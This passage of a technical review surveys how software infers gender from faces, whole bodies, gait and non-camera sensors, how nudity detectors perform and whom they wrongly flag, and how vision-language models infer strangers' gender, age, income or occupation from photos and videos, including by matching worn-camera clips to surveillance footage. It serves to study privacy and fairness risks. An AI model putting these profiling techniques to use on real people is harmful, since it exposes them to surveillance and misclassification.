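Dark skin itself may explain little of the accuracy gap reported in Gender Shades. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes an experiment in which a researcher digitally changed only the skin colour in the same parliamentary portraits and ran them through an open-source classifier. The output barely changed. Other differences between the groups, such as hairstyle, make-up or facial structure, may explain more of the gap, as may a shortage of dark-skinned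 women in the training photographs. The experiment did not test the three commercial products, so it can't show what caused their errors. If the result also holds for them, brightening the picture would not help, but more varied training photographs might.

Some freely available software still showed the gap in 2026. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three widely used tools on faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two of the tools, InsightFace and DeepFace, did worst on Black women. InsightFace labelled 39.5% of them correctly on faces from the older version and 58.5% on those from the newer one. DeepFace's figures were 32.5% and 58.5%. On the older faces, both tools scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The third tool, FairFace, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race. Its makers trained it on photographs balanced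 by race, gender and age, which supports the training-data explanation.

The tools' accuracy varies with people's looks as well as their race. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that the tools made more mistakes about women when the generator had been asked for unflattering traits. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found a milder version of this pattern in Amazon Rekognition, whose precision was 100% for women deemed attractive and 88.96% for women deemed unattractive. Results for men barely changed. These tools seem to have learned to identify women partly by conventional attractiveness.

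The latest review of commercial products, Ferreira and Valença's *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (2026), compared documents about Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI with a list of 19 good practices. It did not measure error rates. Google had removed gender labels from its product because it considered inferring gender from appearance a problem. Amazon and Face++ still offered gender recognition and disclosed little about their training data.

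### Gender from the whole body

Faces in street footage are often too small, blurred or turned away, so pedestrian attribute recognition uses the whole figure. A typical system labels each person with attributes such as gender, age band, hair length, hat, backpack, type of shoe, and the colour of upper and lower clothing. Researchers commonly train on PETA (19,000 images) or PA-100K (100,000 images). For video, Chen and colleagues relabelled existing collections of tracklets, which are short sequences that follow one person. Other researchers had built these collections to recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras.

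The easiest way to handle video is to run an image classifier on every frame, but *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* warns that this may be too slow in practice. Most video systems merge the frames first, with the kind of weighted sum described earlier. If $f_t$ is the list of features for frame $t$ and $s_t$ is a learned score for how useful the frame is, a common rule is:

$$f = \sum_t a_t f_t \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

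With three frames and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first frame gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each.

Such weighting works badly if the system learns to give high weight to frames in which something hides the person. *Robust Pedestrian Attribute Recognition Using Group Sparsity for Occlusion Videos* (2021) adds two constraints to the weights. One pushes the system to rely on only a few frames, and the other makes related attributes rely on the same frames. For example, if a parked car hides a woman's legs for half the clip, the classifiers for shoes and trousers should both ignore that half, but a classifier for hats can still use it.

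For gender, whole-body systems score in the low nineties on surveillance tracklets like those Chen and colleagues used.

### Gender from gait, with the face removed

Software can infer gender even when it discards the face, the clothes and the colours. It reduces each frame either to a silhouette, a white figure on a black background, or to a skeleton, a set of points for the joints. *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021) explains that silhouettes take little computing but change with clothes and bags, while skeletons depend less on clothing and camera angle but take more computing to estimate.

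The way people walk gives some indication of their gender. In *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion* (2026), women on a treadmill took 100.8 steps a minute on average, with a stride of 0.99 metres, and men took 94.4 steps with a stride of 1.06 metres. A stride is two steps, so both groups walked at about 50 metres a minute, because the treadmill ran at a fixed speed. At that speed, a shorter stride requires more steps, and shorter legs probably account for much of the difference. Measurements like these overlap too much between women and men to classify one person, so researchers train networks on the full movement.

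Catruna, Cosma and Radoi (2021), in *From Face to Gait*, trained a network to detect gender from skeletons of 17 joints and compared it with face analysis. They used videos of 226 people walking towards the camera and tested on 46 people whom the network had not seen. To remove the effect of body size, they divided horizontal distances by shoulder width and vertical distances by torso length. The skeleton network reached an F1 score of 92.0% and face analysis 91.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. When people had changed clothes, the scores were 92.7% and 87.6%, again with wide margins of error. The scaling removes differences in height but not in the ratio of hip width to shoulder width, so the network may have used body shape as well as movement.

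Catruna and colleagues also trained the network without human labels. Face-analysis software labelled the people who faced the camera, and the skeleton network learned from those labels. It scored 90.7%, almost the same as with correct labels. An operator with enough footage of people's faces could therefore train a gait classifier automatically.

Camera angle is a bigger obstacle. In a second test, with people filmed from 11 directions, a network trained only on frontal views averaged 46.41% and scored 33.33% from five of the directions. A system that gives everyone the same answer would also score 33.33% on a balanced two-way test when F1 is averaged over both genders. Training on labelled footage from every direction raised the average to 88.58%, with scores ranging from 73.33% to 100%. The test included only about a dozen people, so one person could change a score substantially.

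*Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021) reports 87% accuracy in classifying gender from skeletons of people outside the training data. A silhouette-based system in *Real-time and robust multiple-view gender classification using gait features in video surveillance* (2019) reached 98.8% accuracy, but it failed when the software separated the person from the background poorly.

Distance seems to have less effect than expected, although the evidence is incomplete. *Combo-Gait* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used footage of 244 people filmed from close range up to a kilometre away. Its system combines silhouettes of only 64 by 44 pixels with an estimated 3D body model, and it classified sex correctly 91.11% of the time across all distances combined. The paper reports results by distance only for identifying individuals, where accuracy fell from 75.20% at close range to 48.15%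 at a kilometre. Accuracy for sex may well have fallen too.

The most thorough comparison covers sensors that people often consider better for privacy than cameras. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) used eight kinds of sensor at once to record 199 people walking through a laboratory. The table shows accuracy in detecting gender, averaged over women and men so that guessing gives 50%. Ranges show how accuracy varied with sensor position.

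| Sensor | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|
| Ordinary video, as silhouettes | 91.9–97.5% |
| Depth camera | 94.8–99.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 96.6–98.4% |
| Thermal camera | 93.4–99.6% |
| Lidar (laser scanning) | 95.5–99.7% |
| Radar | 48.4–70.8% |
| WiFi signals, two methods | 44.3–78.8% |

Depth and thermal cameras thus revealed gender at least as well as ordinary video reduced to silhouettes. The system probably did not achieve these results by recognising familiar people, because that would also have raised its accuracy for age far above the 20% expected from guessing among five groups, and it stayed near that level.

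However, the test conditions were easy. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 23, who walked alone along a fixed path. The researchers had told them not to wear dresses, baggy clothes or heels. Tight clothes make the outline of the body clearer, but the dress code also removed some of the conventional cues that other systems rely on, so the high scores probably depend a lot on body shape.

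These results complicate a common assumption in research on video privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) counts skeletons among the main families of privacy methods and describes skeletons, depth images and silhouettes as reducing what a recording reveals about appearance. These formats hide a person's face and skin tone, but gender can mostly still be detected from them.

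### What a benchmark score measures

DeepFace's accuracy at detecting gender varies so much between sets of images that a single figure can mean little. Its reported accuracy is 97.44% on IMDB-WIKI, a large collection of photographs, according to *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026). *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measured 93% on computer-generated faces. For images of Black women generated by the older version of Stable Diffusion, accuracy was only 32.5%, as noted above.

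Most of those pictures are also clearer than real footage. Catruna and colleagues found that blur, hats and glasses caused errors in face analysis even when people walked straight towards the camera.

The reference answers also limit what these tests can show. For photographs, they usually come from annotators who judged gender by appearance. For generated faces, they come from the prompt, so every face in a picture generated from "a group of three Black women" counts as a woman's. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* found that FairFace matched the prompt 99.7% of the time and CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, 99.9% of the time. But image generators tend to produce women who are easy to recognise as women, so such faces are probably easier to classify than those of people in a street. The same paper found that FairFace,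 CLIP and DeepFace agreed closely with one another. This is weak evidence that they are right about real people, because all three may have learned the same conventions.

Gender is harder to detect in young children. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on real photographs and found that they separated male from female faces almost perfectly for every race. Results varied far more by age than by race, most noticeably for children under ten, whose faces differ less by sex.

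*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) summarises a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, who tested commercial services on photographs grouped by the gender hashtags attached to them. The services did consistently worse on transgender people than on others. Their error rate for non-binary people was 100%, and better training would not have lowered it because the services could only output "male" or "female".

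Gait research has hardly begun to measure these errors. Todt and colleagues used self-reported gender, but left out anyone who gave a custom answer or none, about three of the 199 participants. They warn that their system probably learned signs of biological sex and will therefore misclassify some people.

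## Detecting nudity: methods and test results

Nudity detectors have F1 scores above 0.95 in some tests and below 0.25 in others. Much of this gap arises because some tests use more difficult pictures. Researchers also disagree about what a detector should find.

### What counts as nudity

Nudity usually means that certain parts of the body are uncovered. Definitions of semi-nudity vary more. PA-HMDB51, for example, labels a bare chest "semi-nudity" and shorts "partial nudity". Sexual content depends on what people are doing, so it can include a clothed couple and exclude a patient undressed for an operation.

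The main question about an intimate image is often whether the person in it agreed to its being shared. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) treats intimate images shared without consent as a separate problem that needs its own research. A classifier that receives only the picture cannot detect whether the person consented, because the pixels are the same either way.

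In *SenBen*, Akyon and Temizel (2026) labelled 13,999 frames from 157 films using 16 tags, including separate tags for nudity, implied nudity, nudity in art, immodesty, sexual activity and medical procedures.

Most datasets are cruder, and the same label can mean different things in different datasets. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023), an earlier comparison by the same two researchers, used two collections with a "sexy" category. The category includes explicit nudity as well as bikinis and lingerie in one collection, LSPD, but excludes explicit nudity in the other. A safety checker from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, had an F1 score of 0.623 for "sexy" on LSPD and 0.855 on the other collection. The pictures also differ, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

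### From counting skin to applying a written policy

According to Riccio and colleagues, early systems divided the number of skin-coloured pixels in a picture by its total pixels and treated a high ratio as a sign of explicit content. The results depended on lighting, skin colour and a cutoff fixed in advance. These systems could misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies.

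A modern version first divides the person into regions. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses this ratio to measure how much skin appears in AI-generated pictures:

$$\text{skin exposure} = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

Each $A$ is an area in pixels, and $A_{\text{body}}$ excludes the face so that portraits do not get high scores. If a swimmer in trunks takes up 80,000 pixels, of which 60,000 are bare body, the ratio is 0.75. For someone wearing only a thick jumper, it might be 30,000 out of 80,000, or about 0.38. The swimmer scores twice as high, although most people would consider the other person more exposed.

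Neural classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead. Many sort pictures into safe and "not safe for work" (NSFW), an internet term for sexual, violent or otherwise offensive content. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three designs. The first scores a picture on each of five categories: drawings, hentai (sexual cartoons), neutral, porn and sexy. The second feeds features from CLIP, the general model that matches pictures with text, into a small trained classifier. The third compares a picture's CLIP features with those of 17 NSFW concepts and flags the picture if any is close enough.

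The operator still has to turn the scores into a decision. With the five-category classifier, Leu and colleagues flagged a picture if its porn score exceeded 0.7. *Large image datasets* (2020) instead added up the hentai, porn and sexy scores from a similar classifier. This sum averaged 0.859 out of 1 for the bikini pictures in ImageNet, a widely used photograph collection.

Body-part detectors draw a box around each exposed part and name it, so an operator can choose which parts count. The best known, NudeNet, has 18 labels. *SafeVision* (2025) treats a picture as unsafe if NudeNet's nudity score exceeds 0.5. *SHIFT* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.6 and counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and the belly, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach counts as inappropriate.

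The newest approach is to give a vision-language model the picture and a written policy. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 10,000 pictures in 11 categories, from sexual content to spam. OpenAI's GPT-4V had an overall F1 score of 0.61 when asked only whether a picture was safe, 0.68 when given definitions as well, and 0.71 when also told to forget its own definition. For sexual pictures, GPT-4V scored 0.847, compared with 0.785 for the best specialised classifier and 0.624 for NudeNet.

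Even people can find a policy hard to apply. The three annotators in that study had an agreement score of 0.47 across all categories, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

General models are also expensive to run on video. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 per 1,000 pictures. In 2026, Akyon and Temizel paid $5.80 for 2,000 frames with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. At that rate, an hour of footage sampled at one frame a second still costs about $10.

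### From frames to a verdict on a video

Traditional methods label the frames of a video one by one, as Moreira, Avila and colleagues, in *Pornography Classification*, point out. The system then needs a rule for combining the results. The simplest rule is to flag the video if the classifier flags any sampled frame. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of innocent frames, and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent video after sampling $n$ frames is:

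$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The table compares a lax cut-off, at which the classifier wrongly flags 1% of frames without nudity, with a strict one, at which it wrongly flags 0.1%. In the last column, the classifier uses the lax cut-off but flags a video only if at least three of its frames exceed it.

| Frames sampled | Lax, any frame | Strict, any frame | Lax, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
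| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 7.9% |

Errors in real video are correlated because neighbouring frames look alike. A classifier that mistakes a beige sofa for skin will probably do so in many frames. The any-frame rules therefore perform better than in the table, and the three-frame rule performs worse.

Sampling fewer frames reduces false alarms but misses brief nudity. Suppose someone is naked for one second of a one-minute video. Eight evenly spaced frames are 7.5 seconds apart, so the chance that one falls within that second is about 13%. Sampling every half second would capture the nudity in two frames, but that takes 120 frames in total, and two are still too few for the three-frame rule.

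Some systems also analyse motion. *A Motion-based Approach for Real-time Detection* is based on the observation that the correct label for a frame can depend on the frames around it. For instance, a close-up of a bare shoulder could come from a soap advertisement or a pornographic film. In *Spatiotemporal CNNs for Pornography Detection in Videos*, da Silva and Marana (2018) tested networks that process several frames together and reached 95.1% accuracy on the Pornography-800 dataset.

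### The research videos

Pornography-800 consists of 400 pornographic and 400 non-pornographic videos, nearly 80 hours in all. According to *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016), half of the non-pornographic videos were randomly selected from the internet. The other 200 were chosen to be difficult and come from searches such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming".

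An accuracy of 95.1% means about 39 errors in 800 videos. If all of them were among the 200 difficult videos, the error rate on those videos would be about 20%.

Moreira and colleagues later assembled Pornography-2k, which contains 2,000 videos totalling 140 hours. Both collections test pornography detection, so they provide little evidence of how well a method would detect nudity in home camera footage of someone walking undressed from the shower.

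Such material is also hard to share. The *110K Sensitive Video Dataset* contains only features that networks computed from the videos. This limits the spread of the footage, but other researchers cannot check the labels against it or process it with a newer network.

### Accuracy on harder pictures

Detectors already score close to the maximum on older image collections. In *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, the best network had an F1 score of 0.952 on LSPD and 0.991 on a collection labelled either "safe" or "adult".

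Nudity is much harder to detect in film frames. Akyon and Temizel tested NudeNet on 2,000 of them and measured an F1 score of 0.238 for its body-part detector and 0.117 for its whole-image classifier. They explain that most such tools were trained on pictures in which explicit content fills the frame, whereas in a film it may be small, partly hidden or in the background. Only 88 of the test frames are tagged for nudity, so even a modest number of false alarms lowers F1 considerably.

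General models did better in the same test, although their scores cover all 16 tags, including violence and drugs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.658 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.806. Gemini had an advantage because it wrote the first version of the labels, which a single researcher then corrected.

In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) compared their own commercial product with other tools on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of Qu and colleagues' collection. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

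| Tool | Unsafe pictures caught | Precision | Safe pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 40.7% | 91.2% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76.1% | 86.8% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 78.2% | 74.0% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 83.0% | 86.2% | 25% |
| KidsNanny | 89.3% | 83.2% | 33% |

The precision figures look good mainly because 65% of the pictures are unsafe. Google's ShieldGemma-2 had a precision of 64.96%, almost exactly what a tool would get by flagging every picture. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Qu and colleagues found even the safe pictures by searching for unsafe content. On pictures without people, all the tools wrongly flagged only about 1%.

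### Who gets flagged by mistake

Leu and colleagues ran their three classifiers on web photographs that contained nothing unsafe, so every flag was an error. The table shows the share of photographs wrongly flagged, by the perceived gender and skin tone of the people in them.

| Classifier | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
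| CLIP with trained classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| CLIP with 17 concepts | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

Bare skin does not fully explain why the classifiers flagged women more often than men. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the result, and for the CLIP model with a trained classifier these were mostly women's faces. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face rather than the much more exposed man beside her. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those had traits associated with femininity. Photographs of people eating also caused false alarms, and the system based on 17 concepts wrongly flagged sausages and doughnuts.

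The results for skin tone are harder to interpret. All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often, but there were about eight times as many pictures of them, and the 0.1% for darker skin represents a single picture. A classifier that fails to detect dark skin would produce fewer false alarms for darker-skinned people but miss more real nudity. Leu and colleagues did not measure misses, so their results do not establish whether this happened.

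Paintings and sculptures cause a different kind of disagreement. Riccio and colleagues count all artistic nudes as safe. On 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, Yahoo's classifier wrongly flagged 35.8%, NudeNet 8.0% and a detector from the dating app Bumble 7.4%. Bumble's detector and NudeNet flagged female nudes more often than male ones, while Yahoo's classifier flagged both at almost the same rate. On 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed, the three detectors flagged between 21.5% and 47.9%.

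Bumble's detector was more lenient than the other two, flagging only 72.2% of a set of pornographic pictures compared with about 95% for the others. It did not seem to be better at recognising art. *MONET* (2026), a project that assembled pictures for training image generators, used the same company's detector with a cautious cut-off. At that setting, the detector rejected mild or even safe images, including sculptures and paintings.

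Unlike Riccio and colleagues, Qu and colleagues judged a picture by its content, whatever its style. They found that classifiers trained on photographs often missed nudity in AI-generated pictures that looked like art. So if a classifier ignores a painted nude, Riccio and colleagues would count that as correct, but Qu and colleagues might count it as an error.

These tests give no separate error rates for breastfeeding or medical images. There is some anecdotal evidence on pregnancy. The Story Exchange's *New Investigation Reveals AI Tools Are Sexualizing Women's Bodies in Photos* (2023) describes an investigation in which The Guardian ran pictures, such as one of a pregnant woman's belly, through commercial tools and concluded that the tools often sexualise women.

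### When nudity is rare

Precision falls as nudity becomes rarer, even if the error rate is very low. Suppose an operator scans a million clips, one in 1,000 of which shows nudity, and the classifier catches 90% of those. It then correctly flags 900 clips. The number of innocent clips it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent clips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
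|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.4% | 3,996 | 18% |
| 2.1% | 20,979 | 4% |

The two higher rates are close to those Leu and colleagues measured for the five-category classifier and the trained CLIP classifier on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Rates for whole clips could be higher, because the classifier has several chances to make a mistake in each clip.

Anyone who checks the flagged clips will mostly see people who were dressed, many of them probably women. On MSCOCO, the trained CLIP classifier wrongly flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men. If equal numbers of women and men appeared in the clips, about 87% of the false alarms would show women.

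A false alarm does little harm if a phone only warns its owner before they share a picture, but it is far more serious if it leads to a police report. A Google feature gives only a warning and doesn't send the picture to the company, according to *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### Matching against a list of known images

Companies can often search for child sexual abuse material without detecting nudity. They compute a short fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, and compare it with a list of hashes of known illegal images. Some hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so these altered copies still match.

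OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends lists from two child-protection organisations, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation. It also names matching tools, including Meta's PDQ and YouTube's CSAI Match, which finds known videos.

Matching cannot find new material, because nobody has yet added it to a list. To find new material, a company needs a classifier, which can make all the errors described above. OpenAI uses both methods, and its classifier for material that may be new comes from the child-protection organisation Thorn.

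When a parent uploads a new photograph of a toddler in the bath, the picture is not on any list of known images, so it could match only if its fingerprint happened to resemble that of a listed image. A classifier, however, has to judge the picture by its appearance. The general NSFW classifiers in Leu and colleagues' study wrongly flagged some pictures of children, many of which showed babies who were undressed or wearing only nappies.

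## Experiments with general vision-language models

The classifiers described so far need labelled examples of each attribute they detect. Anyone with access to a vision-language model can instead type a question about a stranger's gender, age or income, without training anything. Since 2024, researchers have been testing how accurate the answers are.

### Photographs of rooms and objects

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) began this line of research in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, using pictures from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms. They looked for photographs of places and objects, and only 9.7% of their labels come from pictures that show any part of a person. They asked seven models to infer facts about the poster, such as sex, age, income or place of residence. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4V recognised a football team's logo on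 a dormitory wall and inferred that the resident lived in Wisconsin.

GPT-4V got 77.6% of the 554 labels right. It scored 94.5% for sex, 74.4% for age and 46.3% for income. Google's Gemini-Pro scored only 52.3% for sex, largely because it often replied that it could not infer anyone's sex without a person in the picture.

These scores cover only pictures from which a person had already inferred the attribute. The researchers labelled the pictures by hand, searching the web where necessary, and recorded only what they could reliably infer. They then dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. Scores on a random sample would be lower, because many photographs of kitchens, for example, give no hint of the owner's sex.

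The difference in cost probably matters more than the accuracy. Labelling the pictures took the researchers about 40 hours, worth roughly $1,400, while GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12. A determined person could always spend an evening studying one stranger's photographs, but with a model they could do the same for thousands.

### 508 everyday videos

Zhang and colleagues extended the question to video. They recruited people in China and paid them 5 yuan for each video they had already published on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok. After excluding near-static clips, concerts, screen recordings and the like, they had 508 videos from 58 people. Half the videos are shorter than 26 seconds. About two-thirds are in the third person, and 23% are in the first person.

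The models had to infer seven attributes of the video's creator: gender, age band, education, marital status, monthly income, location and occupation. For each attribute, the models were instructed to list the visual cues, estimate how much each one contributed, state their confidence, and answer "unknown" if the evidence was too weak.

Sixty human judges, with an average age of 23, were given the same instructions and unlimited time. Each watched ten videos. Zhang and colleagues report six judgements per video, so the judges could have covered only about 100 of the 508 videos.

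For each attribute, the table shows the accuracy Zhang and colleagues report. It also shows the share of all videos for which the system gave the right answer, calculated from that accuracy and the abstention rate.

| System and input | Gender | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5-vl-72b, full video | 88% / 38% | 53% / 23% | 46% / 14% |
| qwen-vl-plus, full video | 75% / 61% | 39% / 37% | 35% / 32% |
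| qwen-vl-max, 15 frames | 79% / 62% | 51% / 43% | 32% / 27% |
| gemini-2.5-pro, 15 frames | 78% / 44% | 73% / 48% | 68% / 29% |
| claude-3-7-sonnet, full video | 78% / 45% | 55% / 39% | 31% / 23% |
| Human judges | 67% / 67% | 56% / 56% | 30% / 30% |

The reported accuracy must count only the videos that a model answered, because qwen2.5-vl-72b's accuracy for gender (88.27%) and its abstention rate (56.54%) add up to more than 100%.

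### Are the models superhuman?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best models significantly outperform people on every attribute. These models were more accurate on the videos they answered, but over all videos, no model in the full results identified gender or age correctly as often as the human judges did. For occupation, which had 22 options, qwen-vl-plus was correct slightly more often than the judges, at 32% against 30%.

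Counting every "unknown" as a mistake underrates the models, since a model forced to answer would get some of those videos right. If qwen-vl-max had guessed at random whenever it abstained on gender, its overall accuracy would have been about 73%, the highest of any model under this method and about six percentage points above the human score. The fairest test would compare people and models on only the videos the model answered, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

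The right measure also depends on who is using it. An advertiser with millions of videos can discard those classified as unknown, so 88% accuracy on the remaining 43% is valuable. For someone wondering whether their own video reveals such information about them, the share of all videos classified correctly is more relevant.

In the paper, gpt-4o-mini identified occupation from single frames with 76.86% accuracy when it gave an answer. But it answered in only 3.5% of cases, so it named the right occupation in fewer than 3% of all cases.

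The human baseline may also be unreliable. Of the 63 people originally recruited to supply videos, 39 were women. If the videos split the same way, answering "female" every time would score about 62%, not far below the judges' 67%. The judges' agreement score for gender was also only 0.061, hardly better than chance. This is odd, because people are visible in most of the videos and two viewers should usually agree on whether they see a woman. Perhaps the judges often couldn't tell whether the visible person was the creator, or some of them answered carelessly.

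The paper also contains inconsistencies. The seven abstention rates for qwen2.5-vl-72b are identical to those for the older qwen2-vl-72b, so one set may be a copying error. If so, the 38% for gender could be wrong. The text also reports 91.67% for gpt-4o-mini on gender, although no model exceeds 88.27% in the main results.

All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order on their test as on a general test of image understanding, so newer models would probably score higher.

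### What the answers depend on

Accuracy rose sharply when people were visible. Gender accuracy was about 24 points higher in the videos that showed people most of the time than in those that showed them least. Accuracy was also about 21 points higher for close-ups than for long shots. Age accuracy was 80% for fashion videos and 22% for travel videos. Much of the risk therefore seems to come from ordinary views of faces, bodies and clothes.

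Zhang and colleagues place more weight on behaviour over time. In their frame-shuffling test of qwen2.5-vl-72b, described earlier, gender accuracy hardly changed. Age accuracy was 54.26% with the intact video, 53.70% with shuffled frames and 46.88% with single images. Several views helped with age, but their order made almost no difference. For occupation, the corresponding scores were 42.86%, 39.06% and 38.28%. This pattern would fit a model following a sequence of actions, but the paper marks none of these differences as significant.

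Shuffling lowered accuracy most for marital status, by 11 points, but that drop is based on very few videos. In the main test, the model answered that question for only about one video in ten. If it did the same here, 11 points amounts to about six videos. For income, shuffling raised accuracy by five points, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

The models' explanations were often wrong about what had influenced the answer. Zhang and colleagues recorded how much each object contributed to the answer, according to the model's explanation. They then used an object detector to hide that kind of object throughout the video and asked the question again. If the explanation was right, hiding an important object should have lowered accuracy.

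For location, the model's stated contribution from mobile phones was 92.9%, but hiding the phones raised accuracy by 8.59 points. Across objects, the stated and measured contributions correlated fairly well for gender (0.71) and age (0.60), weakly for occupation (0.35) and not significantly for location (0.17). An auditor who asks a model why it labelled someone an engineer may therefore get a plausible answer that has little to do with the real cause.

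Stated confidence was also unreliable. Gemini-2.5-pro's confidence about gender correlated with its accuracy at 0.63 when it worked from sampled frames, but the correlation disappeared when it worked from full videos.

### Reading the wearer from first-person video

In most of Zhang and colleagues' videos, the creator can appear on screen. Li and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the camera is worn on the head and never shows the wearer's face. They used 5,625 clips of people practising skills such as cooking or sport, and 4,000 clips that another group recorded at home. Each first-person clip has third-person footage of the same activity.

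The reference answers came from the third-person footage. Five crowd workers watched the footage of each participant and chose a gender, one of three races and one of three age groups. The researchers dropped labels with less than 80% confidence. A model's answer therefore counts as correct if it matches what a bystander would have said about the wearer.

The benchmark has seven tasks. Three are to predict the wearer's gender, race and age. The other four are to search a collection for the wearer's other first-person clips, third-person clips of the wearer, clips from the same place, or third-person footage of the same moment. The table gives the best results on the first set of clips. A search counts as correct only if the first clip returned is a match.

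| Task | Baseline | Without special training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Age group | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Wearer's other first-person clips | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| Third-person clips of the wearer | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Same place | not given | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| Same moment | 0.1% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

For the first three tasks, the baseline always gives the most common answer, and for the search tasks it picks a clip at random. On race, the best of six models beat the baseline by about 11 points without any training, similar to the gain for gender. But two of the six did worse than the baseline on race, including the one that was best at gender.

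According to the paper's abstract, models can recover identity, scene, gender and race with 70–80% accuracy without further training. The results support this only for gender. Models had to be trained on similar footage to recognise the wearer or the place, but they then did so impressively. They may have found a wearer's other clips partly by recognising the background, since they were even better at recognising places.

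Specially trained classifiers did not transfer well to the home videos. One version of CLIP scored 68.9% for gender on the kind of footage it was trained on, but 54.7% on the home videos. A general video model with no special training scored 73.2% and 71.3% on the same two kinds of footage. Someone profiling strangers from whatever footage they could find would therefore probably do better with a general model than with one fine-tuned on somebody else's data.

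### The gain from matching with other footage

Li and colleagues describe a student who wears a camera and posts the first-person videos online, while the school's surveillance cameras record them in the corridors. Someone with access to both could find the student in the surveillance footage and learn what the first-person video does not show.

They tested this in two steps. A network trained on paired clips ranks the third-person clips by their similarity to the first-person one. A model then classifies the original clip and the top matches separately and combines the answers by majority vote or weighted average. For the model that was best at gender, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.5% on gender, from 54.0% to 69.1% on race, and from 47.1% to 56.1% on age, which is still far below the baseline.

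The method can help even when it retrieves the wrong person. The top match was the wearer only half of the time, but it shared the wearer's gender in 82% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the network groups similar people together. The effect for gender is smaller than the 82% suggests, because about 76% of top matches would share the wearer's gender even if every wrong match were a random clip. Half of the matches are the wearer, and many of the others would share the wearer's gender by coincidence.

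Matching requires footage that includes the wearer, so the threat comes mainly from the operators of camera networks and people who can obtain their recordings. Learning the wearer's gender would add little for them, because once they find the wearer in the surveillance footage, they can see the wearer's face.

### How often models refuse

Companies train some models to refuse questions about people's race, gender or other personal attributes, even when the picture is clear. This differs from answering "unknown", which means that the evidence is too weak.

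Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-LLaVA*, built a test of such refusals from 2,200 pictures of people. The test includes direct questions about age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, as well as requests for general descriptions, to check whether a model mentions these attributes unprompted. The supplement to the later conference version, *Safe-LLaVA* (2026), adds results for commercial models. Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, asked direct questions about the same five attributes using their own set of 400 pictures.

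| Model | Direct questions refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.5% | Tömekçe and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 100% | *Safe-LLaVA* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.4% | *Safe-LLaVA* |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.8% | Xing and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.0% | Xing and colleagues |
| InternVL3 | 53.7% | Xing and colleagues |

The studies used different pictures and questions, so only large differences in the table mean much. The figure for InternVL3 may also be too high because, according to *Safe-LLaVA*, its apparent refusals mostly express uncertainty, with phrases such as "difficult to determine".

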